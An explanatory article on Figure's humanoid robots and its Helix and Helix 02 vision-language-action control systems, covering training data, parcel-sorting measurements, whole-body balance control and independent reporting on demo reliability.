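# Figure's Helix 02 robot tidies a living room (March 2026), and the plan for a robot in every home

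## Why tidying a room is hard for a robot, and what Figure set out to build

On 9 March 2026 the Californian company Figure published a video of a humanoid robot tidying a living room with nobody steering it. According to Figure's accompanying post, *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy*, the neural network system controlling the robot, Helix 02, had learned the job from data without special-purpose engineering. People disagree about how much such videos prove. Nobody has independently tested any of Figure's home demonstrations, as Modern Robotics' *Leader spotlight* (2026) pointed out in December, and Elon Musk, whose company Tesla builds a competing humanoid, said in November that most humanoid demonstrations were staged.

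### A human shape for human rooms

A humanoid robot is a machine built roughly like a person. *Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes a typical humanoid as having a torso, two arms and two legs, though some variants have simple hands or wheeled legs. The argument for using this shape in a home is that homes are already built for people. Handles are within easy reach of a standing adult, and stairs are made for legs. Brett Adcock, Figure's founder, made this argument in Figure's *Roadmap to a positive future powered by AI*. He wrote that one can either redesign the surroundings for robots and end up with "millions of different types of robots serving unique tasks", or build a single general machine for the surroundings that already exist.

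Walking takes a lot of energy, though. According to Gu and colleagues, current humanoids use more than three times as much energy as a human per unit of weight and distance. Wheels also did well when researchers last tested many such robots on the same course, at the 2015 finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, where teams had an hour to guide robots through eight tasks in a mock disaster zone. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues' *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, a review by members of one of the competing teams, describes robots that combined legs with wheels as very successful on flat floors with little debris, and the winner was one of them. Most living rooms have flat floors, so the human shape is not obviously the best one for picking up toys. The argument for it depends on the same robot also having to climb the stairs, empty the dishwasher and work a shift somewhere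 else.

That breadth was Figure's aim from the start. Adcock, who had sold an online recruitment business and co-founded the air-taxi maker Archer Aviation, started the company in 2022 with $100 million of his own money, according to *Figure*, a profile for the investment firm Contrary (Zou, Parikh and Segal, 2025). He hired engineers from Boston Dynamics, Tesla, Apple and Google. New Atlas reported that he wanted to sell general-purpose robot labourers, whereas Boston Dynamics was running its Atlas humanoid as a research project. The roadmap puts manufacturing, warehousing and retail first, because early humanoids would need structured and repetitive work, and leaves households and care of the elderly for later. In it, Adcock gave the company "extremely low chances of success" and said that unloading a dishwasher was still incredibly challenging for robots.

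### Separate programs, joined by rules

Figure's first chief technology officer, Jerry Pratt, had spent twenty years at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), a Florida laboratory that took second place in the 2015 contest. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (Calvert, 2026), a dissertation from that laboratory, describes how engineers built humanoid behaviour before learned systems arrived. From about 2016 the team wrote each behaviour as a state machine, a program that carries out one step at a time and moves to the next when a hand-written condition comes true. Fixed numbers in the code set where the hands and feet should go relative to an object, so every adjustment meant editing the code.

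In a job like carrying a bowl from a table to a cupboard, a walking program brings the robot to the table and stops it. A rule checks that the body has stopped swaying. While the legs stay still, a reaching program moves the hand to the bowl and a grasping program closes the fingers. Another rule checks the grip, the arm folds in, and the walking program takes the robot to the cupboard, where the series repeats. *Introducing Helix 02*, Figure's January 2026 account of its new system, summarizes this routine as "walk, stop, stabilize, reach, grasp, walk again".

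Engineers divided the work this way because a biped, with its high centre of mass and small base of support, is hard to balance even when its arms are still. Early researchers kept the upper body upright while they studied walking, as Gu and colleagues explain, and kept the legs still while they studied handling objects. The leg controller treated any force on the arms as an external disturbance.

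But the two halves affect each other. A robot standing still stays up only while the vertical line through its centre of mass falls within the area under and between its feet. Figure's first robot weighed 60 kg. A one-kilogram bowl held half a metre in front of such a body moves the combined centre of mass forward by about 8 mm, and the outstretched arm moves it further. A leg controller can compensate for that much. A 20 kg load, the most that robot could carry, would move it by more than 12 cm at the same distance, and the body would have to lean back to compensate. Stepping also disturbs the arm. Each step shifts and tilts the shoulder, so joint angles that put the bowl over the shelf a moment ago now put it somewhere else. Stopping before every reach avoids this but adds a pause each time.

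The joins between programs are fragile because each program relies on the previous one having left things as expected. If the robot stops four centimetres short of the table, a hand that closes at a preset position will miss the object. Atkeson and colleagues collected real cases from the 2015 teams. One team had trouble because the contest's drill bit was slightly longer than the one it had practised with. Another misjudged the height of the ground by 4 cm, and its robot fell. Switching programs can also upset a robot. In Atkeson and colleagues' own controller, a new contact between the robot and the world changed the form of the underlying calculation, and the commands to the joints jumped. To remedy this, they blended the old constraints gradually into the new ones.

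Calvert recalls that IHMC's Atlas took several minutes to get through a door, and perhaps five to ten to pick coloured balls off the floor. The joins were only partly to blame, since the robot itself was slow and its laser scanner needed time to build up a picture. Hand-written behaviour can be faster. By March 2024 a newer IHMC robot had gone through a push door in 14 seconds without stopping, and in April 2026 another approached and opened a pull door twelve times in a row. Calvert compares this with DoorMan, a learned system for humanoids, which averaged 15.4 seconds on doors and succeeded 83% of the time. Figure's description of the older method as slow and brittle therefore fits the crude stop-and-go version better than the best current work.

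The lasting problem is the time it takes to write each behaviour. Even with IHMC's modern tools, an expert needs hours to write a new door behaviour from scratch, and the laboratory's library covers a little over twenty task variants. A family living room can easily hold more kinds of object than that.

Roboticists use the word loco-manipulation for moving through a space and handling objects as one continuous activity. Engineers have not settled whether one controller should do all of it. *Cybo-Waiter* (2026), a humanoid system from the same month as Figure's video, still switches between a walking skill and a separate arm controller. *SEEC* (2025), a method for steadying a walking humanoid's hands, also has two controllers and assumes that the arms are too light to disturb the legs much. That assumption is less reasonable when the robot carries a full toy bin than when it carries a bowl.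 In *HANDOFF* (2026), Yang, Li and colleagues argue for a single controller that covers walking, arm movement and recovery from falls, but concede that these are difficult to learn together from scratch because they call for different skills and objectives. They therefore trained separate teacher networks first and then distilled them into one.

### Programs that learn

The alternative to writing the rules is to train a policy, the learned program that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write it as π(Aₜ | oₜ). Here oₜ is the robot's input at time t, which consists of its camera images, the instruction, and readings from its joints. Aₜ is a short sequence of upcoming movements, and π gives the probability of each possible sequence. The expression contains nothing specific to bowls or cupboards, so that knowledge has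 to come from training, and there are two main ways to supply it.

In imitation learning, the robot learns a task by reproducing an expert's demonstrations. The expert is often a person who controls the robot remotely (teleoperation) while a computer records the camera images and the movements. Training then adjusts the network until it produces similar movements from similar images. To teach the bowl task, a person might repeat it many times with the bowl in different places. Fifty demonstrations were enough for ACT, a 2023 method, to learn fine two-handed skills on a fixed bench. Broader ability takes far more data. Kadam and Parsa give about 10,000 hours of robot data for π0, a general model from the company Physical Intelligence. Such recordings are expensive and hard to scale, and a policy trained on them tends to compound its errors, because a small error puts the robot in a position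 that no demonstrator showed it, where the next error is likely to be larger.

Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrator. The policy tries actions and receives a numerical reward, for instance for staying upright and moving at the requested speed. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the reward at one moment and γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. Early attempts mostly end in falls, so engineers usually train the policy in simulation, where falls do no damage and many copies of the robot can practise at once, and then move it to the real machine. A simulator never matches the world exactly, but Gu and colleagues report that this approach has become prevalent for whole-body humanoid motion because trial and error without demonstrations is often prohibitively inefficient for a body with so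 many joints.

Neither method by itself gives a robot the meaning of the word "bowl". A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs robot movements. Developers usually start with a network that has already learned from pictures and text on the web to connect the word with the look of many bowls, then train it further on robot data. Google DeepMind introduced the term in 2023 with its RT-2 model. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) counts a model as a VLA only if it generates the control commands itself. This excludes systems that only choose among ready-made skills, such as a language model placed on top of the old state machine.

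The output of learned control is hard to predict, which makes safety hard to quantify. *Safe Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation via Combined Model and Learning-based Control* (2026) gives this as a reason to keep some conventional control in the loop. When a state machine fails, an engineer can at least see which rule was responsible. Learned control also hasn't ended the division between deciding and balancing. Kadam and Parsa found that most humanoid VLAs still depend on a separately trained whole-body controller.

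### Why a home is harder than a factory station

Figure's earlier robots worked at a BMW plant in South Carolina, where they picked up car parts and put them in position. Zou and colleagues report that by November 2024 Figure was claiming a thousand placements a day. The work demands precision, but the plant supplies the same parts to the same place every shift, and engineers can rearrange the station to suit the robot.

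The layout of a living room changes daily, and the gap between sofa and table may be too narrow for a robot to walk through facing forwards. Musk's example of a staged demonstration was a robot that could no longer find an apple once someone had moved the table under it. Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some VLAs with near-perfect scores on standard tests fail after small changes to the scene. More varied training appears to help. Physical Intelligence tested the effect of leaving out parts of the training data for π0.5, a later model, and found that data from other robots and other environments was important for performance in homes that were new to the model.

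Clutter makes tidying harder. Toys in a heap hide one another, and pulling one out moves the rest. Toys on the floor also limit where the robot can step until it picks them up. Figure noted that many of the actions need two hands. Some require the robot to free a hand partway through, so it has to find somewhere to put what that hand was holding.

Cloth is also hard for a robot to handle. Six numbers are enough to describe where a wooden block is, three for position and three for orientation, even after the robot picks it up, but no short list of numbers can describe a crumpled towel. *Unfolding the Literature* (Longhini, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains that a force applied to cloth changes its shape as well as its position. How the shape changes depends on stiffness, stretch and friction, which differ between fabrics. Simulation helps less with cloth than with walking, because fast cloth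 simulators sacrifice accuracy for speed. Much of the research on folding and flattening also starts with the fabric spread on a table, whereas a towel in a living room may be hanging off a chair. Few autonomous systems could handle cloth outside the laboratory when *Learning to unfold cloth* (2026) appeared, a month before Figure's video.

The length of the job makes all of this worse. If a robot handles each object correctly 95% of the time and never gets a second try, it will move twenty objects without a mistake only about 36% of the time. To do better, it has to fail less often at each object, or detect that a toy has slipped from its fingers and go back for it.

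## 2025: the first Helix controls the upper body

In February 2025 Figure introduced Helix, the VLA that Helix 02 was developed from. It controlled the robot's head, torso, arms and fingers but not its legs, so it did not have to deal with balance. In its announcement post, *Helix*, Figure called the model the first VLA to control a humanoid's entire upper body continuously and at high speed.

### A slow network and a fast one

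When someone asks the robot to pick up a toy cactus, the request goes to System 2, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). System 2 also receives a camera image and the current positions of the robot's wrists and fingers. It condenses these inputs into a single list of numbers, called a latent vector, that summarizes the scene and the goal. Training determines what the numbers encode, and if it goes well they encode something like "grasp the small green object on the left". System 2 produces a new vector seven to nine times a second and puts it in memory that both networks share.

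System 1 is a much smaller network, with 80 million parameters. It combines the latest vector with newer camera images and readings from the body. It outputs targets 200 times a second for 35 degrees of freedom, meaning 35 separate ways the upper body can move. These cover the position and angle of each wrist, the bend and spread of the fingers, and the direction of the torso and head. System 1 also estimates what percentage of the task is complete, which makes it easier to run one behaviour after another.

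Helix has two networks for speed, since a large network needs more computation for every answer. *OpenHelix* (Cui, Ding and colleagues, 2025), a study of such two-part designs, reports that the 55-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's RT-2 ran at one to three answers a second and the 5-billion version at about five, whereas small policies without knowledge from the web run at around 50. A hand moving at half a metre per second travels about 6 cm between two System 2 updates, more than the width of many toy blocks, but only 2.5 mm between two System 1 commands. Figure's design therefore relies on the large network for the meaning of words, which it learned from the web, and on the small one for quick corrections. The names System 1 and System 2 come from psychology, where some theorists use them for fast, automatic thought and slow, deliberate thought.

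Because the two networks run at different speeds, the vector always describes a moment that has just passed. Figure allowed for this in training by feeding System 2 slightly older images than System 1, with a gap that matched the real delay on the robot.

It is unclear how much the slow network contributes in such designs. Cui and colleagues built their own two-part system and tested it on a simulated table. Performance barely changed when they ran the large model once every sixty steps of the small one instead of at every step, even with moving objects. The vector mostly encoded the instruction, and it stayed nearly constant while a block slid across the table. On sequences of five tasks with standard instructions, the small model alone completed an average of 3.27 tasks before failing, and the combined system completed 3.30. With reworded instructions the difference was larger, 1.42 against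 1.72. The combined system's average on the reworded instructions rose to 2.26 after the researchers also trained the vector to predict the arm's movements, which forced more visual information into it.

Helix may not have this weakness. Figure trained both networks together, using errors in the movements to correct the vector as well. In the versions with these scores, by contrast, the large model's own parameters stayed fixed. Figure disclosed too little for outsiders to check. In Cui and colleagues' comparison of two-part systems, the entries for Helix's vision-language model, its training and the form of its vector are blank.

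### Learning from 500 hours of teleoperation

Figure trained Helix on about 500 hours of teleoperated movement, which several operators recorded on several robots. A VLA also needs an instruction for each movement, and writing thousands of them by hand would be slow. So Figure ran short clips from the robots' cameras through a separate vision-language model, which generated an instruction that could have led to the movement in each clip.

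Helix learns to reproduce an operator's movements. Let xₜ be the camera images and body readings at time t, ℓ the instruction, and aₜ the operator's movement. System 2 computes a vector zₛ = S2(xₛ, ℓ) at a slightly earlier time s, and System 1 computes a movement âₜ = S1(xₜ, zₛ). Training adjusts the parameters of both networks to minimize the average difference between âₜ and aₜ, which Figure calls a standard regression loss.

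Regression has a known drawback when a task can be done well in several ways. If half the operators pick up a mug by the handle and half by the rim, the movement with the smallest average error may lie between the two and miss both. Many other developers use diffusion or flow matching, which build a movement step by step from random noise and can produce one of several good options. Kadam and Parsa report that flow matching had become the default in leading systems by November 2026, though they consider regression the fastest to run and well suited to narrow tasks. Figure later found that coaching its operators to use the same technique improved results significantly. This is consistent with averaging having been part of the problem, but consistent demonstrations help most imitation learners.

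The 500 hours were about a twentieth of what Physical Intelligence used for π0. Figure presented this as a sign of efficiency. That would be true if the two models performed equally well, but Figure published no results from a test used on both.

### What the February videos showed

In one video, two robots running identical copies of Helix put away groceries that Figure says neither had encountered before. They coordinated through spoken-style prompts. For example, one robot was told to hand a bag of cookies to the robot on its right, and the second was told to take the bag and put it in an open drawer. The prompts largely assigned the robots' roles, since each specified what one robot should do with a particular object, although Figure wrote that no explicit role assignment was needed.

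In the other main demonstration, robots picked up unfamiliar household objects on request. Asked for "the desert item", a robot chose a toy cactus from among other things and grasped it with the nearer hand. This suggests that System 2's web knowledge influenced the robot's actions, because teleoperated grasping alone would not teach it to connect a cactus with deserts.

Figure reported that in systematic testing the robots "successfully handled thousands of novel items in clutter", and that it had kept every object used in training out of the tests. It did not give the number of attempts or the success rate, so readers cannot tell how often the robots failed. It also gave no figures for the groceries. The post includes precise numbers for the size and speed of the networks but almost none for the robots' performance.

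Figure also wrote that skills that once took hundreds of demonstrations could now be obtained instantly by talking to the robot. The videos give this some support for picking things up, but each new chore in the rest of 2025 came with its own training data.

### Parcel sorting, where Figure published measurements

A week after introducing Helix, Figure applied it to sorting parcels. The robot takes packages from a conveyor belt and turns each one so the barcode faces down for a scanner. The job suits a robot that cannot yet walk around by itself. It is also much easier to score than tidying, because each parcel can be timed and its label checked for readability.

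Figure's *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics* described changes to System 1. The most important was stereo vision. The original System 1 could only estimate depth from a single viewpoint, and merging images from two cameras raised the rate of work by 60%. Figure also found that careful selection of demonstrations mattered more than their number. Engineers removed slow and failed attempts but kept those in which the operator recovered from chance problems, such as a parcel shifting. A model trained on the selected recordings used a third less data and worked 40% faster than one trained on the full set. Eight hours of good demonstrations were enough to train a usable policy.

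Figure also made the robot faster without any additional training. System 1 plans its movements in short batches of commands, and a batch of 200 normally takes one second to carry out. Figure's software replaced it with 160 commands spaced evenly along the same path and sent them at the same rate, so the movement took 0.8 seconds. This let the robot work faster than the demonstrations it had learned from, although those came from people operating a robot remotely, which is slower than using one's own hands. When Figure sped the movements up by more than 50%, they became too imprecise and people often had to reset the system.

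About three months later, *Scaling Helix* reported Figure's best published Helix experiment that year. Figure trained the same network on roughly 10, 20, 40 and 60 hours of parcel demonstrations, changing nothing else. As the data increased from roughly 10 to 60 hours, the average time per parcel fell from 6.84 to 4.31 seconds, and the share of parcels with the barcode facing the right way rose from 88.2% to 94.4%.

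Six times the data cut errors by about half, from 11.8% to 5.6%. Figure reasonably concluded that performance was still rising steadily and that the model still needed more data. If errors kept falling at the same rate with each sixfold increase in data, reaching 1% would take nearly 4,000 hours of demonstrations for this one job. This estimate is very rough because it extrapolates from two points, and better-chosen data could reduce the hours needed. Figure ran the tests itself and did not report how many parcels they covered.

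The network changed as well. The original System 1 worked out a batch of movements from what its cameras showed at that instant, carried it out, and only then took a new look. It issued 200 commands a second but did not look at the scene 200 times a second. It also had no record of the past, so it could turn the same parcel over twice or stall, because nothing in its input showed how long it had been waiting. Figure added three things:

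- a short visual memory of recent camera frames, which cut about half a second from each parcel
- a history of the robot's own recent positions, which allowed it to revise its plan more often without losing track of the movement
- readings of the forces that the robot exerts, which allowed it to stop pushing down when a parcel touched the belt

A larger version of System 1 then cut the time to 4.05 seconds. The summary at the top of Figure's post pairs that time with a barcode success rate of about 95%, but the detailed results give the faster version's accuracy only as above 92%, so the two numbers in the summary may come from different versions of the model.

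The robot learned some habits directly from the demonstrations. It patted plastic bags flat before scanning them, as its operators had done, though nobody had written a rule for it. It needed only a few extra recordings of people waiting with an outstretched hand to learn to hand over a parcel instead of putting it on the belt.

### Towels and dishes

In August 2025 Figure applied the system to folding towels. *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* claims "Same architecture, data-only change", meaning that Figure kept the same network and training settings and supplied only a new dataset. The video shows a robot taking towels from a mixed pile, tracing an edge with its thumb to find a corner, and putting back extra towels picked up by mistake. *Helix Loads the Dishwasher*, published in September, makes the same claim about separating stacked plates, turning glasses over between two hands, and placing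 them in racks that tolerate errors of about a centimetre.

If this is right, it is an advantage over hand-written behaviour, since few rules for parcels would carry over to towels. But the parcel work qualifies the claim, because Helix needed stereo vision, memory and force readings before it sorted parcels well. Figure wrote that neither more data nor a better design would have been enough alone. The evidence shows only that one design, after several months of improvement, could be trained for three different jobs. Figure refers to both "the same model" and "the same architecture", so it is hard to tell whether one trained network did all three jobs or each job had its own copy.

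Figure published no success rate for towels or dishes. Billy Perrigo visited the company's headquarters for TIME (2025) about a week after Figure posted a video of a robot folding five towels in a row. Perrigo watched two robots of the same model fold towels and drop them into baskets. More often than not, the towel caught on the edge of the basket, the robot froze, and an engineer had to restart the sequence. A robot that fails at least half the time would get through five towels in a row on at most about 3% of tries, so either conditions in the video were easier or it captured an unusually good run.

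Adcock told TIME that the robot had learned to fold towels from only 80 hours of video footage. That is two working weeks for one person, who need not be an expert programmer. But a household has many chores, and the recordings also have to cover the variety of homes where a robot might do them. Collecting all of that by teleoperation would take many robots and operators.

### Filming people instead of robots

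Figure responded with Project Go-Big, announced in September 2025. It planned to film people doing ordinary things at home, using cameras that record roughly what the person sees, and to use the footage for pretraining, a first, broad round of training before a model learns particular tasks. Collecting data this way requires no robot, and people can work at normal speed. Figure argued that humanoids are especially suited to learning from such footage because their viewpoint and joints resemble ours.

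The homes came from Brookfield, a property and investment company. When it announced the partnership, Figure said Brookfield had more than 100,000 residential units and was also investing in Figure. Filming had already begun. Figure also collected footage at its own offices, where Perrigo saw about a dozen people in headsets and "HUMAN" T-shirts moving around a mock kitchen, careful to keep their hands in view of the camera.

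The first result came from *Project Go-Big*, in which Figure reported training Helix to navigate a home using only human video, with no demonstrations on a robot. Given a request such as "Walk to the kitchen table", the network used camera images to continuously set the robot's forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turning. Figure's videos show robots walking through furnished rooms, but the company again gave no success rate.

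Human video should work better for navigation than for any other part of housework. When a person walks to the fridge, the camera's path shows their speed and turns, which is almost the form of command the robot needs. The difference between their legs and the robot's doesn't matter, because a separate controller handles the steps. Figure had trained that controller by trial and error in simulation, so "no robot-specific data" describes how the robot chose its route, not how it learned to walk.

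Hand skills are harder to learn from video, which shows where someone's fingers go when they fold a shirt but not how hard they press. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made this objection within days of the announcement, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. Brooks co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and has decades of experience with humanoids. He also has a commercial interest in the question, because he now runs a company that builds wheeled warehouse robots. He argued that learning from raw data had succeeded in speech and images partly because engineers already knew how to capture and prepare the right signals. Engineers have no such tradition for touch, he wrote, and current data collection mostly leaves it out. He also observed that the homes in Figure's videos were far tidier than real ones.

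Figure's parcel results support part of this, since force readings had improved the robot's handling, but they do not show that video is useless for manipulation. A policy might learn from video of people what to do and in what order, and learn how much pressure to apply from a smaller amount of robot data. Later evidence favours that possibility. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports Figure's September 2026 result that robots completed 56% of trials in unfamiliar homes after training that included its human-behaviour dataset, and 9% without it. Other developers also train on human video. Kadam and Parsa list 20,000 hours of first-person footage used for GR00T N1.7, a robot model from the chipmaker Nvidia.

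### Figure 03

In October 2025 the company unveiled Figure 03, a robot it designed around Helix and for the home. Figure said each new camera had twice the frame rate of the old ones, a quarter of the delay and a 60% wider field of view. Each palm also has a camera. When the robot reaches into a cupboard, its arm and the cupboard can block the view from the head, but the palm camera still shows what the fingers are approaching.

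The fingertips are softer than those of Figure 02, the previous model, so more of each finger touches the object. They contain sensors that Figure developed after finding that those on the market wore out too easily. The sensors can detect three grams of force, which Figure says is about the weight of a paperclip, and are meant to detect when an object starts to slip, before it falls. They give the robot a sense of touch, which partly answers Brooks's objection. But ordinary video of people contains no touch readings, so a policy has to learn how to use them from recordings made on the robot.

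Figure 03 is about 1.68 m tall and 9% lighter than its predecessor, and it has a soft covering, partly for safety. It charges at 2 kW through coils in its feet when it steps onto a stand, and it can upload its recordings over a fast wireless link for further training. Figure also redesigned the parts for mass production, replacing much of the machining with casting and moulding. Its designers told TIME that the components cost 90% less to make.

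The robot was finished in late September, only a week before a video team from the magazine filmed it at Adcock's home. It loaded a dishwasher and cleared clutter from a table, but had more trouble folding T-shirts. According to the video published with Perrigo's *What I Learned Watching a Humanoid Robot Do Laundry* (2025), the robot "often struggled" even in these tightly controlled conditions. It could put dishes in the machine, but a person had to start the wash and help if it dropped something. Adcock told the magazine that the company was "not there yet" in making the robot ready for homes, but thought it could get there in 2026.

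In August, Perrigo had watched a Figure 02, running the software intended for the new robot, try to load a washing machine. Twice in a row it dropped a piece of clothing and could not pick it up, and an engineer removed it with a litter-picker. On the third try the robot loaded everything. When Perrigo asked how the company would get from there to a robot that could do anything, Adcock replied that "data fixes almost all of this at this point".

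The parcel experiment gives some reason to think more data would make the robot drop fewer clothes. Picking up a dropped garment is a different problem, because the robot has to bend or crouch without falling while reaching for it. The Helix that Figure described in 2025 controlled the upper body and could give the legs only a speed and a direction.

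## January 2026: Helix 02 controls the whole body

With Helix 02, Figure extended the network that moves the robot's arms to also move its legs, and added a layer beneath it, System 0, that keeps the body balanced. Ngo (2026), in *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task*, dates the first demonstration to 27 January 2026, eleven months after the first Helix. In that demonstration, a Figure 03 robot emptied a dishwasher, put the dishes away across the kitchen and reloaded the dishwasher.

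### From an instruction to the motors

Figure gives "Walk to the dishwasher and open it" as an example instruction. System 2, the slow vision-language network, receives this sentence along with camera images of the kitchen. As in the first Helix, it outputs latent vectors that summarize the scene and the goal, and this instruction needs a series of them. While the robot crosses the room, the vector might encode something like "go to the white appliance on the left", and after the robot arrives, something like "pull the top of the door down". System 2 does not plan footsteps or coordinate the limbs.

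System 1 receives the vector, images from the cameras in the head and palms, forces from the touch sensors in the fingertips, and the current positions of the robot's joints. From these it outputs a target position for every joint, from the ankles to the fingers, 200 times a second.

Opening a dishwasher shows why the legs belong in the same output as the arms. The door swings down into the space where the robot would stand to reach the handle, so the robot has to back away or lean back while pulling. A network that sets the hips, knees and arms together can learn this as one movement. It can also start raising the hand before the feet have stopped.

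The force each motor must apply depends on more than the target pose. Holding an arm out takes more force with a plate in the hand, even if every joint is at the same angle. System 0 controls this force. It receives System 1's targets, the measured state of the joints and the motion of the robot's base, and it sends commands to the motors 1,000 times a second, or five times for each target. If the door sticks and then gives way, System 0 can start to correct the robot's balance before the next target arrives.

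Over a four-minute task, System 1 outputs about 48,000 sets of joint targets and System 0 about 240,000 sets of motor commands. Few of these are separate decisions, because successive joint targets are 5 milliseconds apart and usually almost the same. Figure has not said how often System 1 receives a new image.

System 2 would be too slow to keep the robot upright. If the robot behaves like a pole with its centre of mass 0.9 m above the ankles, its lean grows roughly as exp(t/0.3) once it begins to topple, where t is the time in seconds. The lean grows by half in an eighth of a second, which is about the interval between System 2's vectors in the first Helix, but by less than 2% in the 5 milliseconds between System 1's targets.

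By this estimate, 1,000 corrections a second is more than balance requires. *SONIC* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a learned whole-body controller from Nvidia that runs only 50 times a second on the Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid, while simpler control loops at the joints run between its updates. Figure's higher rate probably helps more with sudden contacts than with balance, because forces change within a few milliseconds when a heel lands or a hand knocks against a worktop.

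### How System 0 learned to move

System 0 has 10 million parameters, an eighth as many as System 1 had in the first Helix. Figure trained it on more than 1,000 hours of recorded human movement and said it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++. Engineers who train a walking robot by reinforcement learning usually write a separate reward for each behaviour, such as walking, turning or crouching. Figure used one objective for all of them, known as motion tracking, which is to follow a recorded human motion as closely as possible.

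Before training, software must fit each recorded pose to the robot's joints, because a person's limbs have different proportions and a different range of movement. This step, called retargeting, loses some of the data. Luo and colleagues began with about 700 hours of motion capture and kept 611 after removing movements that their robot could not perform, including climbing stairs and sitting. The mix of movements also matters for housework. Clips of handling objects or using tools made up less than 8% of their training set, about half the share of combat moves. Figure has not published what its 1,000 hours contain.

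The fitted recordings still contain only poses, so the policy has to learn motor commands by trial and error in simulation. The modern form of this method comes from computer animation. *DeepMimic* (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018) used it to teach simulated characters to walk, do cartwheels and land backflips. *BeyondMimic* (Liao, Truong and colleagues, 2025) made it work for sprints and cartwheels on a real humanoid. Figure's short description of System 0 fits the general method in these papers, but Figure has not published its reward, and the details may differ.

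In the general method, each practice run starts with the simulated robot in a pose from somewhere in a recording. The policy receives the state of the body and the motion it should follow, and outputs a target angle for each joint. A simple control loop at the joint turns the difference between the target and the actual angle into a force. The simulator then calculates how the body moves, and the reward measures how well it followed the recording. Liao and colleagues calculate the reward at each moment as

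r = exp(−P/σ₁²) + exp(−O/σ₂²) + exp(−V/σ₃²) + exp(−W/σ₄²) − λ₁L − λ₂S − λ₃C

The terms are:

- P, the average squared distance between selected parts of the robot's body and their positions in the recording
- O, the same kind of average for the direction in which each part points
- V and W, the averages for how fast each part travels and how fast it rotates
- σ₁ to σ₄, which set how large an error the reward tolerates before it drops sharply
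- L, a penalty for pushing a joint towards the end of its range
- S, a penalty for abrupt changes from one command to the next, which would make the robot shake
- C, a penalty for body parts that collide with each other
- λ₁ to λ₃, which set how much each penalty counts

Each exponential equals 1 when the robot follows the recording perfectly and approaches 0 as the error grows. Luo and colleagues use a similar reward with an extra term for the head, wrists and ankles, for which σ is 10 cm. The term is 0.91 when these parts are off by 3 cm, 0.37 at 10 cm and 0.02 at 20 cm. It has twice the weight of any other tracking term, which makes sense for a robot that has to put its hands and feet in the right place. They also penalize the robot for shaking its wrists and head, which would spill a drink or blur a camera image.

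The policy learns to maximize the discounted sum of these rewards, with γ = 0.99 in SONIC. At 50 steps a second, a reward two seconds away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. The policy can learn to take a wide step now to avoid a fall a second later, but it can't learn from this reward that the dishwasher has to be open before the plates go in, so the layers above it have to handle the order of steps in the chore.

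Peng and colleagues found that two choices about the practice runs were crucial for difficult movements. The first was to start runs at random points in the recording. A character that always starts a backflip from the ground earns little reward for jumping until it can land, so it may never learn to jump. If some runs start in mid-air, it can learn the landing first. Similarly, a household robot can practise rising from a crouch before it has learned to get down into one. The second was to end the run when the character fell. Otherwise, early training consists mostly of a body struggling on the floor, and the network uses much of its capacity to model that.

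Liao and colleagues made two further changes that matter for long recordings on real robots. They divided each recording into one-second pieces and trained the policy more often on the pieces where it failed. They also stopped penalizing the robot's limbs for drifting away from the recorded path across the floor. If a push moves the robot 20 cm to the left, the target poses for its limbs move with it, so the robot keeps walking naturally instead of lunging back. In a home, something else then has to detect the drift, which System 1 can do in Helix 02 because it receives camera images.

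To prepare the policy for real floors and motors, engineers vary the simulated physics during training, a technique called domain randomization. Figure calls its randomization "extensive" but doesn't give the ranges. Luo and colleagues report varying static friction between 0.3 and 1.6, moving the centre of mass of the robot's base by up to 10 cm, and pushing the robot at random, changing its horizontal velocity by up to half a metre per second in each direction. They also shifted the target positions by up to 5 cm, which should help the controller cope with slightly wrong targets from a network like System 1.

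Figure trained System 0 in more than 200,000 simulated environments at once, so one simulated hour in each adds up to almost 23 years of practice. The number of environments is large but not exceptional, since Nvidia's biggest run was set to use 4,096 on each of 128 processors, or more than 500,000 in total.

Published tests suggest that the method works well. In simulation, Nvidia's largest controller, with 42 million parameters, followed 99.6% of movements of kinds it had not been trained on, and one with 1.2 million followed 98.0%. System 0 is between them in size, so it is probably large enough for ordinary movement. On the real robot, the largest controller completed 123 of 124 motions. Its upper body was about as accurate as in simulation, but the average error at the feet rose from 29 to 54 mm. An error of 5 cm does not matter on an open floor but could matter between a sofa and a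 coffee table.

Luo and colleagues also tested Figure's main argument for motion tracking, that one general objective can replace rewards written for each behaviour. Across commanded speeds from 0 to 5 metres per second, their controller stayed upright in 98.5% of simulated runs, compared with 43% for a specialist walking controller. This shows that a general controller can be at least as stable as a specialist. But most of the gap came at speeds above 2 metres per second, so the comparison gives little evidence about which is better at the slower speeds suitable for a home.

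Figure has published no such comparison for System 0. Its engineers could delete 109,504 lines of code, which makes the software easier to extend but does not show that the robot falls less often. Some hand-written control remained. In a later post about its factory, Figure wrote that System 0 had until then been "blind to the world in front of it". It worked on flat ground, but stairs, ramps and uneven floors required hand-tuned mode changes and help from an operator. If a toy lay in the robot's path, System 1 had to steer the foot around it, because System 0 could react only after the foot touched it.

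Figure then trained a version of System 0 that also receives a 3D reconstruction of the surroundings from the head cameras. The company says this version climbs real stairs after training on stairs only in simulation. TechRepublic's *Figure 03 Humanoid Robot Climbs Ladder Autonomously in New Demo* reports that Figure later showed a robot with the updated model climbing a ladder.

### In what sense Helix 02 is a single neural network

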